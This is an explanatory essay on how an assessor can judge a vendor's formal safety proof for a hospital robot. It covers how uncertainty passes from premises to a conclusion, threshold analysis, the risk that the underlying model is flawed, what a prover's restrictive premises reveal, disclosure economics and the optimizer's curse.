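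If nobody else has a reason to test a premise, the assessor can create one by publishing a challenge in Naor's sense and offering a prize, or requiring the vendor to pay for one. A small prize that goes unclaimed for a month is little evidence for the premise if refuting it would take a year of work.

In the last question, "weaker" has Naor's sense, which is that the premise belongs to a class that is easier to refute. A single premise that entails the conclusion can't be weaker in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. The walking-speed premise is weaker in both senses, because it entails nothing about the robot without the other five. That makes it easier to accept on its own, but the vendor's conclusion depends on all six premises being true.

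## Working out how much confidence the premises pass to the conclusion

An assessor who has examined the vendor's six premises will rarely be certain of them all. If they are 99% sure of each one, a proof checker can't calculate how sure they should be that the robot always stops in time, but probability theory gives a minimum.

### Adding up the doubts

The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a statement that is 99% probable has an uncertainty of 1%. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning on this result, which Patrick Suppes first established in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). The proof has two steps:

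1. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
2. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The sum counts a case with one false premise once and a case with three false premises three times, so it can be too large but never too small.

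*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates the second step with a matchbox of length 1 that holds two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two premises have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

With 20 premises at 99% each, the uncertainties add up to 20%, so the proof guarantees only 80% confidence in the conclusion. If the premises are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which is also the confidence in the conclusion if nothing else supports it. With 100 premises at 99%, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To guarantee 95% confidence from 20 premises, an assessor has to be 99.75% sure of each.

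Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this arithmetic to part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The part concerned whether a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident about future events.

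### Premises that fail together

The sum of the premises' probabilities of being false equals the conclusion's probability of being false if no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. (Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the failures are independent.) Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that this worst case is always possible when the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. An assessor who knows only the individual probabilities therefore can't find a lower upper bound than this sum.

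Many arguments don't need every premise. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, the bound guarantees nothing about the claim that exactly 629 are Democrats. But the claim that at least 600 are Democrats can be false only if 30 or more of those reports are wrong. On average about 6.3 are wrong, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.3 ÷ 30, or 21%. If the errors are independent, that probability is less than one in a billion.

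Suppose a robot has three sensors, each with a 10% chance of failing to detect a person, and stops if at least two of them detect one. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more sensors fail is 2.8%. If the sensors always fail exactly two at a time, it is 15%, the maximum possible. If they fail only when fog blinds all three at once, it is 10%. A vendor who reports 2.8% has assumed independence, and the assessor should add that assumption to the list of premises. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but owes its strength to an unstated assumption of this kind.

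They also suggest checking most carefully the premises that add the most uncertainty to the conclusion. In the original proof, each of the vendor's premises adds its full uncertainty. For the robot with three sensors, the premise about each sensor adds only half of its uncertainty, because a single sensor failure does no harm.

### What the minimum leaves out

The 80% is a minimum rather than an estimate, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If the assessor is 82% sure that all 20 premises are true, and thinks the robot has an even chance of being safe if any of them is false, their confidence in the conclusion should be 82% + 0.5 × 18% = 91%. The 82% comes from the proof, and the other 9 percentage points come from what the assessor knows about robots.

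Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the sum or the product for general use in safety cases, though they had proposed both. Both methods nearly always give very low results and barely reflect how the argument works. Two claims may support the same point in different ways, so having both should raise confidence. This is a good reason not to use the sum as an estimate, but the sum is still correct as a minimum.

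The minimum is useless for some premises. Line 5 of the vendor's proof makes a claim about everyone who will ever approach the robot, so one running child makes it false. An assessor can be almost certain that this will happen within a few years, so the minimum guarantees nothing, even if the robot is safe in nearly every encounter. It is then more useful to ask how far the premise can be from the truth before the proof fails, and how often it is that far off.

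### Threshold values

Sensitivity analysis answers the first of these questions by changing a premise and repeating the calculation. The original robot travels up to 0.7 m and takes up to 0.6 s to stop. If a person approaches at v metres per second, the gap closes by up to 0.7 + 0.6v metres. The gap is at least 2 m when the robot detects the person, so the proof holds as long as v is below

(2 − 0.7) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.17 m/s.

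This is the threshold value for the approach speed, the value at which the conclusion stops following. The vendor assumed 1.5 m/s, so it had some room to spare. The other premises have thresholds too:

| Premise | Vendor's figure | Threshold if the other figures are right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's top speed | 2 m/s | 2.39 m/s |
| Reaction delay | 0.1 s | 0.21 s |
| Braking | 4 m/s² | 3.03 m/s² |
| Distance at detection | 2 m | 1.6 m |
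| Approach speed | 1.5 m/s | 2.17 m/s |

Each threshold depends on the other figures. If a busy processor raises the robot's reaction delay from 0.1 s to 0.3 s, the robot travels 1.1 m and needs 0.8 s to stop. The threshold for the approach speed then falls to (2 − 1.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 m/s, and the proof fails at the vendor's own figure of 1.5 m/s. A vendor that reports only the 2.17 m/s threshold overstates how much error its proof can tolerate.

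Small errors can also add up. If all five figures are 10% worse than the vendor stated, none reaches its threshold in the table, but the gap closes by 2.1 m and the robot detects the person at only 1.8 m. Errors of 6% in all five are just enough to make the proof fail. An assessor should therefore ask for the formula and try several changes at once, starting with those that have a common cause, such as a worn battery that weakens the brakes and slows the processor.

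### From a threshold to a share of encounters

To find out how often the approach speed exceeds its threshold, the assessor can measure how fast people walk towards the robot. The frequencies in this table are invented for illustration:

| Approach speed | Encounters out of 10,000 | Covered if the delay is 0.1 s? | Covered if the delay is 0.3 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 m/s | 6,500 | Yes | Yes |
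| 1.1 to 1.5 m/s | 3,200 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 to 2.17 m/s | 270 | Yes | No |
| Above 2.17 m/s | 30 | No | No |

Line 5 is false in 300 of these encounters. With a delay of 0.1 s, the calculation still covers 270 of them but not the other 30, which are 0.3% of all encounters. If the robot meets 200 people a day, that is about 220 uncovered encounters a year. With a delay of 0.3 s, the uncovered share is 35%.

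An uncovered encounter won't necessarily end in a collision, since the robot may be moving slowly or the person may step aside. If the other premises hold, at most 0.3% of encounters end in a collision.

The delay may also vary. Suppose it is 0.3 s in 1% of encounters and 0.1 s in the rest. If long delays are no more common when people hurry, the uncovered share is about 0.65%. But a crowded corridor may both slow the processor and make people rush. Without knowing how long delays and hurrying are related, the assessor can say only that the share is between 0.3% and 1.3%. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends reporting such a range when there is no evidence for independence.

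Showing that an event is rare takes many observations, as with the sensor's misses. To be 95% confident that people move faster than 2.17 m/s in fewer than 0.3% of encounters, the assessor would need to observe about 1,000 encounters in which nobody did.

### When the proof yields a probability

Some proofs allow for rare failures and conclude that the probability of harm is below a stated figure, such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. To find the overall probability, an assessor also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X means that the harm occurs and A that the argument is sound, then

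P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the proved risk is 10⁻⁹, the chance that the model behind it is wrong is 10⁻³, and the chance of harm if the model is wrong is 10⁻². The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is ten thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof that lowers the proved risk to 10⁻¹² leaves the total at 10⁻⁵. Making the model ten times less likely to be wrong lowers the total tenfold. A prover who wants to reduce the real risk should therefore work on the model, for example by letting it allow more behaviour than the real system shows.

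If a proof shows that harm never occurs, the proved risk is zero and only the second term remains. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this version for certifying software. Software without faults never fails, so the probability of failure is the chance that there is a fault times the chance of failure if there is one.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can go wrong into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because it left out radioactivity, which also heats the Earth but had not yet been discovered. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving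 lithium-7. Errors of calculation are common even where lives are at stake. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

A proof checker removes most errors of calculation. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) estimates that formal mathematics is orders of magnitude more reliable than ordinary refereed papers. Errors in the theory and the model remain, so even when a checked proof puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, the part of the risk that comes from the argument being wrong can still be large.

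The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, was flawed in this way. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it, and a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety. But nobody could observe an Earth that had been destroyed, so people would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed.

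### Can anyone estimate the chance that the model is wrong?

One objection is that the 10⁻³ and the 10⁻² are guesses, and that combining them with a proved figure makes the result untrustworthy. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, partly support this objection. They found little evidence that any method of quantifying such confidence gives trustworthy results, and they showed that the methods they reviewed can give implausible ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about its seals.

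However, an assessor who leaves out the second term has set it to zero, which is a much less plausible estimate than 10⁻⁵. It implies that the model can't be wrong, or that a wrong model can't lead to harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Anyone who accepts that as the overall risk must believe that the second term is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has a long enough record of reliable arguments to support that.

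The *Challenger* case shows the danger of trusting the first term alone, since the managers gave too little weight to unknowns in their figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people can't avoid using rough and disputed probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

An assessor can at least look for evidence about the size of the second term. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious errors must be more common than this, because many never lead to a retraction. The figure is only a rough guide for a proof about robots, since it comes from medicine. A record of how often earlier models of similar robots turned out to be wrong would be better evidence.

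The assessor can also give ranges. If the chance of a wrong model is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², and the chance of harm in that case is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the second term is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. Even the lowest value is a hundred times the proved risk. If the regulator's limit is 10⁻³, this may be enough to approve the system, but if the limit is 10⁻⁶, it falls inside the range and the assessor needs more evidence.

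Ord and colleagues also work backwards from the risk people would accept. Suppose society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the second term has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The collider's defenders would then need a reason to believe the chance is that low, and the safety report did not give one.

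An error in the model could mean that the risk is higher or lower than the proof claims, but when the claimed risk is 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be at most 10⁻⁹ lower and could be far higher. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) explains that people should go back to their earlier estimate if an argument turns out to be worthless, so an argument they trust at 99% can lower a probability at most about a hundredfold. By contrast, someone who gives one lottery ticket among a billion a one-in-a-billion chance has no reason to raise it, because a flaw in their understanding of the lottery favours that ticket no more than any other.

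An assessor can also overdo the correction. *Advancing Certainty* argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. If an assessor adds 10⁻⁵ to every risk without looking at the system, no proof could satisfy a limit below 10⁻⁵. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument can reduce the allowance. Suppose the robot also has a bumper that cuts the power, with its own proof that the risk is below 10⁻⁹. If each model independently has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁶, and the second term falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But if both proofs assume a dry floor, a puddle can invalidate both, and the second argument may add very little.

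None of these calculations accounts for how the premises were chosen. An assessor may be 99% sure of a premise because 99 out of 100 premises that look equally plausible have turned out to be true, but people wrote those premises down for all sorts of reasons. If the vendor searched for premises that the assessor would accept, the share of false ones may be much higher than 1%. Likewise, the probability that the model is wrong may be much higher than 10⁻³.

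## What to infer from the assumptions the prover chose

An assessor who can't check a premise can still ask why the prover included it. Suppose the proof for the vendor's next robot assumes a dry floor. Hospitals mop their corridors, so the vendor would sell more robots with a proof that also covered wet floors. Its choice of the narrower proof is therefore evidence about how the robot behaves on a wet floor.

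A premise provides this kind of evidence only if it excludes cases customers care about. The premise that the robot never moves faster than 2 m/s just describes the product, and no customer would pay more for a proof that also covered 50 m/s.

### Why a prover keeps a restrictive premise

A proven property may fail without an assumption the prover chose. A 2011 proof about TLS 1.1 assumed that a rejection does not reveal its cause, and a 2013 attack showed that the protocol is insecure without that assumption.

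Alternatively, the property may hold without the premise, but nobody has proved that it does. For example, the hardness result for Max-Cut depended on the Unique Games Conjecture until the direct proofs of October 2026.

Some premises are conventions, such as the abstract group in Lindell's Bluetooth proof. Others come from earlier work, like the entry points in Anthropic's proofs, which the fuzz-test writers had chosen for their own reasons.

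If a premise is conventional or inherited, readers can infer little from its presence about whether the property depends on it. The property may still depend on it, as the attack on Bluetooth pairing showed.

Other people's proofs and the vendor's earlier documents help an assessor tell these explanations apart. A conventional premise also appears in proofs by people with no stake in the product, including some written before the product existed. An inherited premise appears in the vendor's earlier documents, often in the same words. If several independent teams have tried and failed to do without the premise, the wider proof is probably hard.

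The gap between the assumed speed and the threshold is another clue. For the original robot, the vendor assumed that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s, well below the threshold of 2.17 m/s. For the faster robot, the threshold is only about 0.68 m/s, and the vendor assumed 0.6 m/s. A figure from a study of pedestrians could be above or below the threshold, but a figure chosen to rescue the proof has to be below it. A measured figure can also be close to the threshold by chance, so the assessor should ask where the 0.6 m/s came from before drawing a conclusion.

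### How the prover's ability changes the inference

A small model with invented figures shows how much an assessor can infer. Let A be the dry-floor premise and H the statement that the property holds without A, so that the robot also stops in time on wet floors. Before seeing the proof, the assessor gives H a probability of 0.8. If H is true, the vendor has probability q of finding a proof that doesn't need A, and submits it if found. If H is false, the vendor has to use A.

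Imagine 1,000 vendors in this position, all with q = 0.9. H is true for 800 of them, and 720 of these find the unrestricted proof. The other 80 use A, and so do all 200 vendors for whom H is false. Of the 280 proofs that use A, only 80 concern a robot that also stops on wet floors, which is 29%. In general,

P(H | A was used) = 0.8(1 − q) ÷ (0.8(1 − q) + 0.2).

| Chance q of finding the unrestricted proof if H is true | Probability of H once the vendor has used A |
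|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

If a prover rarely finds proofs, the assessor learns almost nothing from its use of A, because it would have used A whether or not H was true. A prover that nearly always finds proofs would probably have dropped A if it could, so an unexplained premise is more worrying when the prover is more capable. For example, an AI system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture should be able to prove that a robot stops on a wet floor, provided the robot does stop and the vendor knows enough about the floor and the robot's tyres.

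The 29% is not the probability that the robot is safe. If the assessor is 90% sure that the customer's floors will stay dry, and certain of the other premises, the robot always stops in time with a probability of at least

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 93%.

With q = 0.2, the figure would be 98%. Both figures assume that H is equally likely whether the floor is wet or dry. The more certain the assessor is of A, the less H matters, and an assessor who has established that the floors are always dry can ignore H.

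### When the prover never tried

The model assumes that the vendor looked for an unrestricted proof. A vendor with a deadline may have stopped at the first proof that worked, and a vendor following convention may never have thought of dropping A. Let t be the probability that the vendor seriously tried to do without A, given that H is true. The chance that it found the unrestricted proof is then tq instead of q.

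| Prover | t | q | Probability of H once the prover has used A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with plenty of time | 1 | 0.9 | 29% |
| Capable, with a tight deadline | 0.3 | 0.9 | 74% |
| Capable, but A is a convention | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78% |
| Weak, with plenty of time | 1 | 0.2 | 76% |

The prover's ability matters only if it used that ability on this question. An assessor can estimate t from the cost of an attempt and the value of success. If a proof for wet floors would bring in a million euros of extra sales and an attempt costs 20,000 euros, a vendor should try even if it expects only a 10% chance of success. AI provers make attempts cheaper, so cost becomes a less convincing explanation for not trying.

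A deadline is a more plausible explanation for a premise in the first version of a proof than in the fifth. Convention also becomes a less plausible explanation once a competitor has published a proof that covers wet floors, because the vendor then has an obvious reason to try to cover them too.

It is easy to set t too low, because t refers only to vendors whose robots can stop on wet floors. Engineers who have watched their robot brake well on a wet floor are more likely to attempt the proof than engineers who have watched it slide. So even if only 30% of all vendors try, the share may be much higher in that group.

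The model also assumes that a vendor who can't prove H has to use A. In practice, the vendor might weaken the definition of "safe" instead. A proof without the dry-floor premise is therefore reassuring only if the vendor has not put something else in its place.

### Why buyers read silence as bad news

Economists have studied the same inference in ordinary sales. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman whose chart projects a lower lifetime cost for one model. Such a projection depends on assumptions about fuel prices and how long a furnace lasts. The salesman chose which chart to show, so the buyer has reason to wonder what the other charts show.

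Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show how far a buyer can take this suspicion. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows it. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. They can also conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. Since buyers assume the worst the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

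An assessor can read a restrictive premise the way they would read one of these labels. If the vendor's proof assumes at most 1 mm of water on the floor, the assessor should suspect that the vendor can't prove the same result for 2 mm.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each of them, but not misreport them. The proof has three steps:

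1. The salesman can always report everything. Concealing something is therefore worthwhile only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate of the product's quality at least as high as the full data would.
2. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If some estimates were too high, others would have to be too low.
3. By step 1, none is too low. So none is too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

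This works only if the buyer responds to what the salesman reports. Milgrom describes another, less natural outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. A regulator could produce a similar outcome by treating all valid proofs alike, whatever their premises, because vendors would then have no reason to drop a premise.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Similarly, if a vendor submits five out of 50 braking test results, the assessor should assume that the other 45 are no better than the worst of the five. This assumption is unnecessary if the assessor picks the five at random.

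Grossman and Milgrom rely on conditions that hold for some premises and not for others:

| Condition | Does it hold for a restrictive premise? |
|---|---|
| The buyer can check whatever the seller discloses | Mostly, because a proof checker can check the wider proof |
| Disclosure costs the seller nothing | Not if the wider proof takes months to write or reveals trade secrets |
| Both sides agree on what counts as better | Yes for wet floors, but not always if the wider proof needs a different premise in exchange |
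| The buyer notices when something is missing | Only if the assessor has found the premise |
| The buyer knows that the seller has the information | Often not, because the vendor may never have tried |

Grossman shows that a warranty can reveal quality, as disclosure does, when quality is too expensive to check. A buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. If the seller offers less than full compensation for a breakdown, buyers infer that the car is poor. Similarly, a vendor that can't prove anything about wet floors could promise to pay for every collision, including those on wet floors. If it excludes wet floors from that promise as well as from its proof, the assessor has a second reason for doubt. However, Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown. A hospital can leave its floors wet, so even an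 honest vendor might refuse to pay for collisions there.

### When the seller may know nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who has bad news from a manager who has no news.

Sellers can hide bad news by staying silent if buyers can't tell whether they know it. Suppose that only 90% of the sellers in Grossman's example know how many apples are in their boxes, and buyers can't tell which sellers these are. Out of 1,000 boxes, 100 have no label because the seller doesn't know the number, and these hold 50 apples on average. A seller who knows that a box holds only 10 can leave it unlabelled too, and buyers may take it for one of the 100. Sellers will do this whenever the true number is lower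 than buyers expect in an unlabelled box.

Buyers and sellers reach a balance when buyers expect about 24 apples in an unlabelled box. Only informed sellers with more than 24 apples then gain by labelling their boxes. Around 216 of the 900 informed sellers have fewer than 24, with an average of 12, so they leave their boxes unlabelled. The average over all 316 unlabelled boxes is then (100 × 50 + 216 × 12) ÷ 316, or about 24, which matches what buyers expect.

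| Sellers who know the number | Informed sellers leave the box unlabelled below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 apples |
| 90% | 24 apples |
| 99% | 9 apples |
| 100% | 0 apples |

Even a small doubt about whether sellers know the number therefore protects quite a lot of them. If 99% know it, those with fewer than 9 apples still gain by staying silent.

Similarly, if some vendors use the dry-floor premise only because they copied it from an old document, a vendor that tried to remove it and failed can keep it without comment and pass for one of them. The assessor can make this harder by finding out which vendors tried. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who each learn with some probability whether the firm has received information. The higher this probability is, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. An assessor who asks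 every vendor whether it attempted the wider proof, and checks some of the answers, should therefore receive more disclosures, including some from vendors that the assessor didn't check.

### Are people sceptical enough?

The theory assumes that buyers think through the seller's position. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or withheld it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver earned more for a more accurate one.

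If everyone reasoned as in Grossman's example, receivers would treat a withheld number as a 1, and senders would have no reason to withhold anything higher. In fact, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough.

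In such a game, a sender gains by withholding a number if receivers guess a higher one. In an invented example, receivers guess 2.5 for any withheld number, so senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by withholding. If 1s and 2s are equally common, the withheld numbers average 1.5, and the guess is too high by 1. If receivers lower their guess to 1.5, a sender with a 2 does better by showing it, and only the 1s stay hidden.

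Professional assessors know their field better than laboratory participants know a new game, and they may be more suspicious. But they get little feedback. If an assessor trusts the dry-floor premise, years may pass before a robot hits someone on a wet floor, and the accident report may then blame the cleaner. The experiment is a reason for such an assessor to be more sceptical than feels natural. It also shows why vendors who expect trusting assessors might leave premises unexplained.

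### Picking the best of many estimates

A vendor that makes several honest estimates and submits the most favorable one can mislead an assessor, even if it conceals no bad news and knowingly uses no false premise. The submitted estimate is probably too good, because the highest of several estimates is often the highest partly due to its error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and whoever relies on such an estimate should expect to be disappointed.

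Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives an example of three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimate for each option is right on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the highest estimate is about 2 on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

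The same thing can happen with premises. Suppose a robot, in the worst case, stops just as it reaches the person, so that the true smallest gap is 0 m. The vendor's engineers write 20 sets of premises, each of which gives a figure for that gap. The figures are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. On average, the largest of the 20 figures is 0.19 m. If the vendor submits the set that produced it, the assessor sees a proof of a comfortable margin that the robot doesn't have. This adds to the danger that a vendor searching through many sets will find a false one that the assessor accepts.

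The usual correction is to combine the estimate with what the assessor already knew, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the smallest gap for similar robots averages 0.05 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A single estimate of 0.19 m with a standard error of 0.1 m deserves the same weight as that average, so the assessor should expect a gap of 0.12 m. But if 0.19 m is the largest of 20 estimates for the same robot, the assessor should expect less than 0.02 m. The assessor therefore needs to know how many sets of assumptions the vendor tried. Seeing all 20 estimates would be better still, because the error in their average is only about 0.02 m.

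The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, as they might if the vendor were choosing between three robot designs. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original article gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error.

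### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The vendor may object that an assessor who considers its motives commits the genetic fallacy, which is to judge an idea by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream is not evidence for or against the ring, which chemists had to test in other ways.

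The objection is right about the derivation, whose validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and about any premise the assessor has verified. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans must be bad because the Nazis introduced one. Overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, so it doesn't matter who banned it first. Likewise, if the assessor has measured the robot's braking, it doesn't matter why the vendor chose the figure it did.

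For an unverified premise, however, the assessor is relying on the vendor's word. The Fallacy Files separates arguments from testimony, and accepts that the origin of testimony affects how much weight it deserves. In an example from the textbook *Fallacies of relevance*, a defence lawyer asks a witness about cheating on her taxes. The question is fair because the jury has to decide whether to believe her, whereas an argument could be judged on its merits. Read the Sequences' *The Genetic Fallacy* adds that people who can't evaluate all the possible chess games themselves trust a move suggested by the computer Deep Blue because they understand the program that found it. An assessor who can't test a premise is in a similar position and has to ask how the vendor arrived at it.

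Motive has a limited effect even on testimony. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that a hospital keeps its corridors dry. An engineer with nothing to gain would state this as a premise with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, so the engineer's statement raises the assessor's confidence to 98%. The vendor would state it with probability 0.95 if true and 0.5 if false, so the vendor's statement raises the assessor's confidence only to 82%.

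The vendor's statement of a premise is still some evidence for it, as long as the vendor is more likely to state the premise when it is true than when it is false. An assessor who concludes that a premise is false because the vendor profits from it does commit the fallacy. But the vendor's choice of premise can make H less probable, because H is about the robot on wet floors, not about how often the floors are wet.

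### What to ask the prover

The assessor can ask the vendor to prove the property without A. If the vendor succeeds, a proof checker can confirm the result, and A no longer matters. If the vendor fails after a serious attempt, t becomes 1. In the model, this lowers the probability of H from 78% to 29% for a capable vendor that had kept A as a convention. The assessor can also give the problem to a second prover. If that prover would find the proof with probability 0.5 when H is true, and its failures are independent of the vendor's, a second failure lowers the probability of H to 17%. Two provers trained in the same way may miss the same proof, so the second failure may lower it by less.

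Refusing to attempt a proof is not the same as failing to find one. But if the attempt would take little effort, success would be valuable, and the vendor gives no reason for refusing, the assessor can assume the worst, as a buyer would about the contents of an unlabelled box.

The opposite request is for a counterexample, a case in which A is false and the property fails. With the original robot's figures, the calculation requires the robot to brake at 3.03 m/s² or more. If it brakes at only 2 m/s² on a soapy floor, it travels 1.2 m and takes 1.1 s to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m in that time. Together they cover 2.85 m, but the gap between them may be only 2 m, so the robot can hit the person. This shows why the premise is there and that the property needs A or something in its place. It also gives the hospital a rule, which is to keep the robot off any floor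 where it brakes at less than 3.03 m/s².

A vendor has little reason to look hard for counterexamples to claims about its own product, so the assessor can offer a prize for finding one, as with other untested premises. The search should include conditions where failures are likely, such as soapy tiles and worn tyres.

Often the vendor has neither a wider proof nor a counterexample, and the assessor can ask to see the failed attempts. An attempt that stops at an equation nobody could solve suggests the proof was too hard. One that ends with the robot travelling further than the gap allows suggests the property fails, unless the attempt used overly cautious figures. The records also show how many sets of premises the vendor tried, which the assessor needs in order to correct for the optimizer's curse.

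Vendors can edit their records of which premises they tried, so dated logs from a proof checker are better evidence than a summary written afterwards. Assessors should also be careful not to penalise a vendor for keeping records. A vendor that tried 20 sets of premises and recorded them all may look worse than one that tried 20 and kept nothing. If assessors penalise the first vendor, others will stop keeping records, and the next assessor will be unable to tell whether a prover tried other premises and failed or never tried them.

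## Why a model that fits the data can still mislead

A vendor may defend an unproved premise by showing that it agrees with past tests. An assessor should insist on this check. If the vendor assumes that its robot always brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the test log contains a stop at 3 m/s², the premise is false. But passing the check means less if the vendor chose the premise after reading the log, because it could have searched for one that both fitted the log and made the robot look safe.

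### When people adopt a model

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) set out a theory of this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. A persuader and a receiver see the same data, which the persuader can't change. The receiver has a prior belief about the state of the world and a default model, which gives the probability of the data in each state. The persuader proposes another model. The receiver adopts it if its probability for the data, averaged over the states according to the prior, is at least as high as the default's. The receiver then updates by Bayes' rule.

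In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. By default, the investor assumes that all the companies had the same unknown chance of success, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and so gives the sixth company a 57% chance. Suppose this model is true. The persuader replies that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The exact record has a probability of 1/60 under the true model and 1/12 under the persuader's. The false model fits five times better, so the investor adopts it.

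A robot vendor could say the same about a robot that failed two tests and passed the next three, by crediting a software update made after the second test.

### The limit on persuasion

The adoption rule limits how far a persuader can move a belief:

1. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's new belief in a state is the prior, times the probability of the data in that state under the proposed model, divided by the overall probability of the data under that model.
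2. The probability of the data in that state is at most 1. The new belief is therefore at most the prior divided by the overall probability.
3. The receiver adopts the model only if this overall probability is at least as high as the default's. The new belief is therefore at most the prior divided by the probability that the default gave the data.

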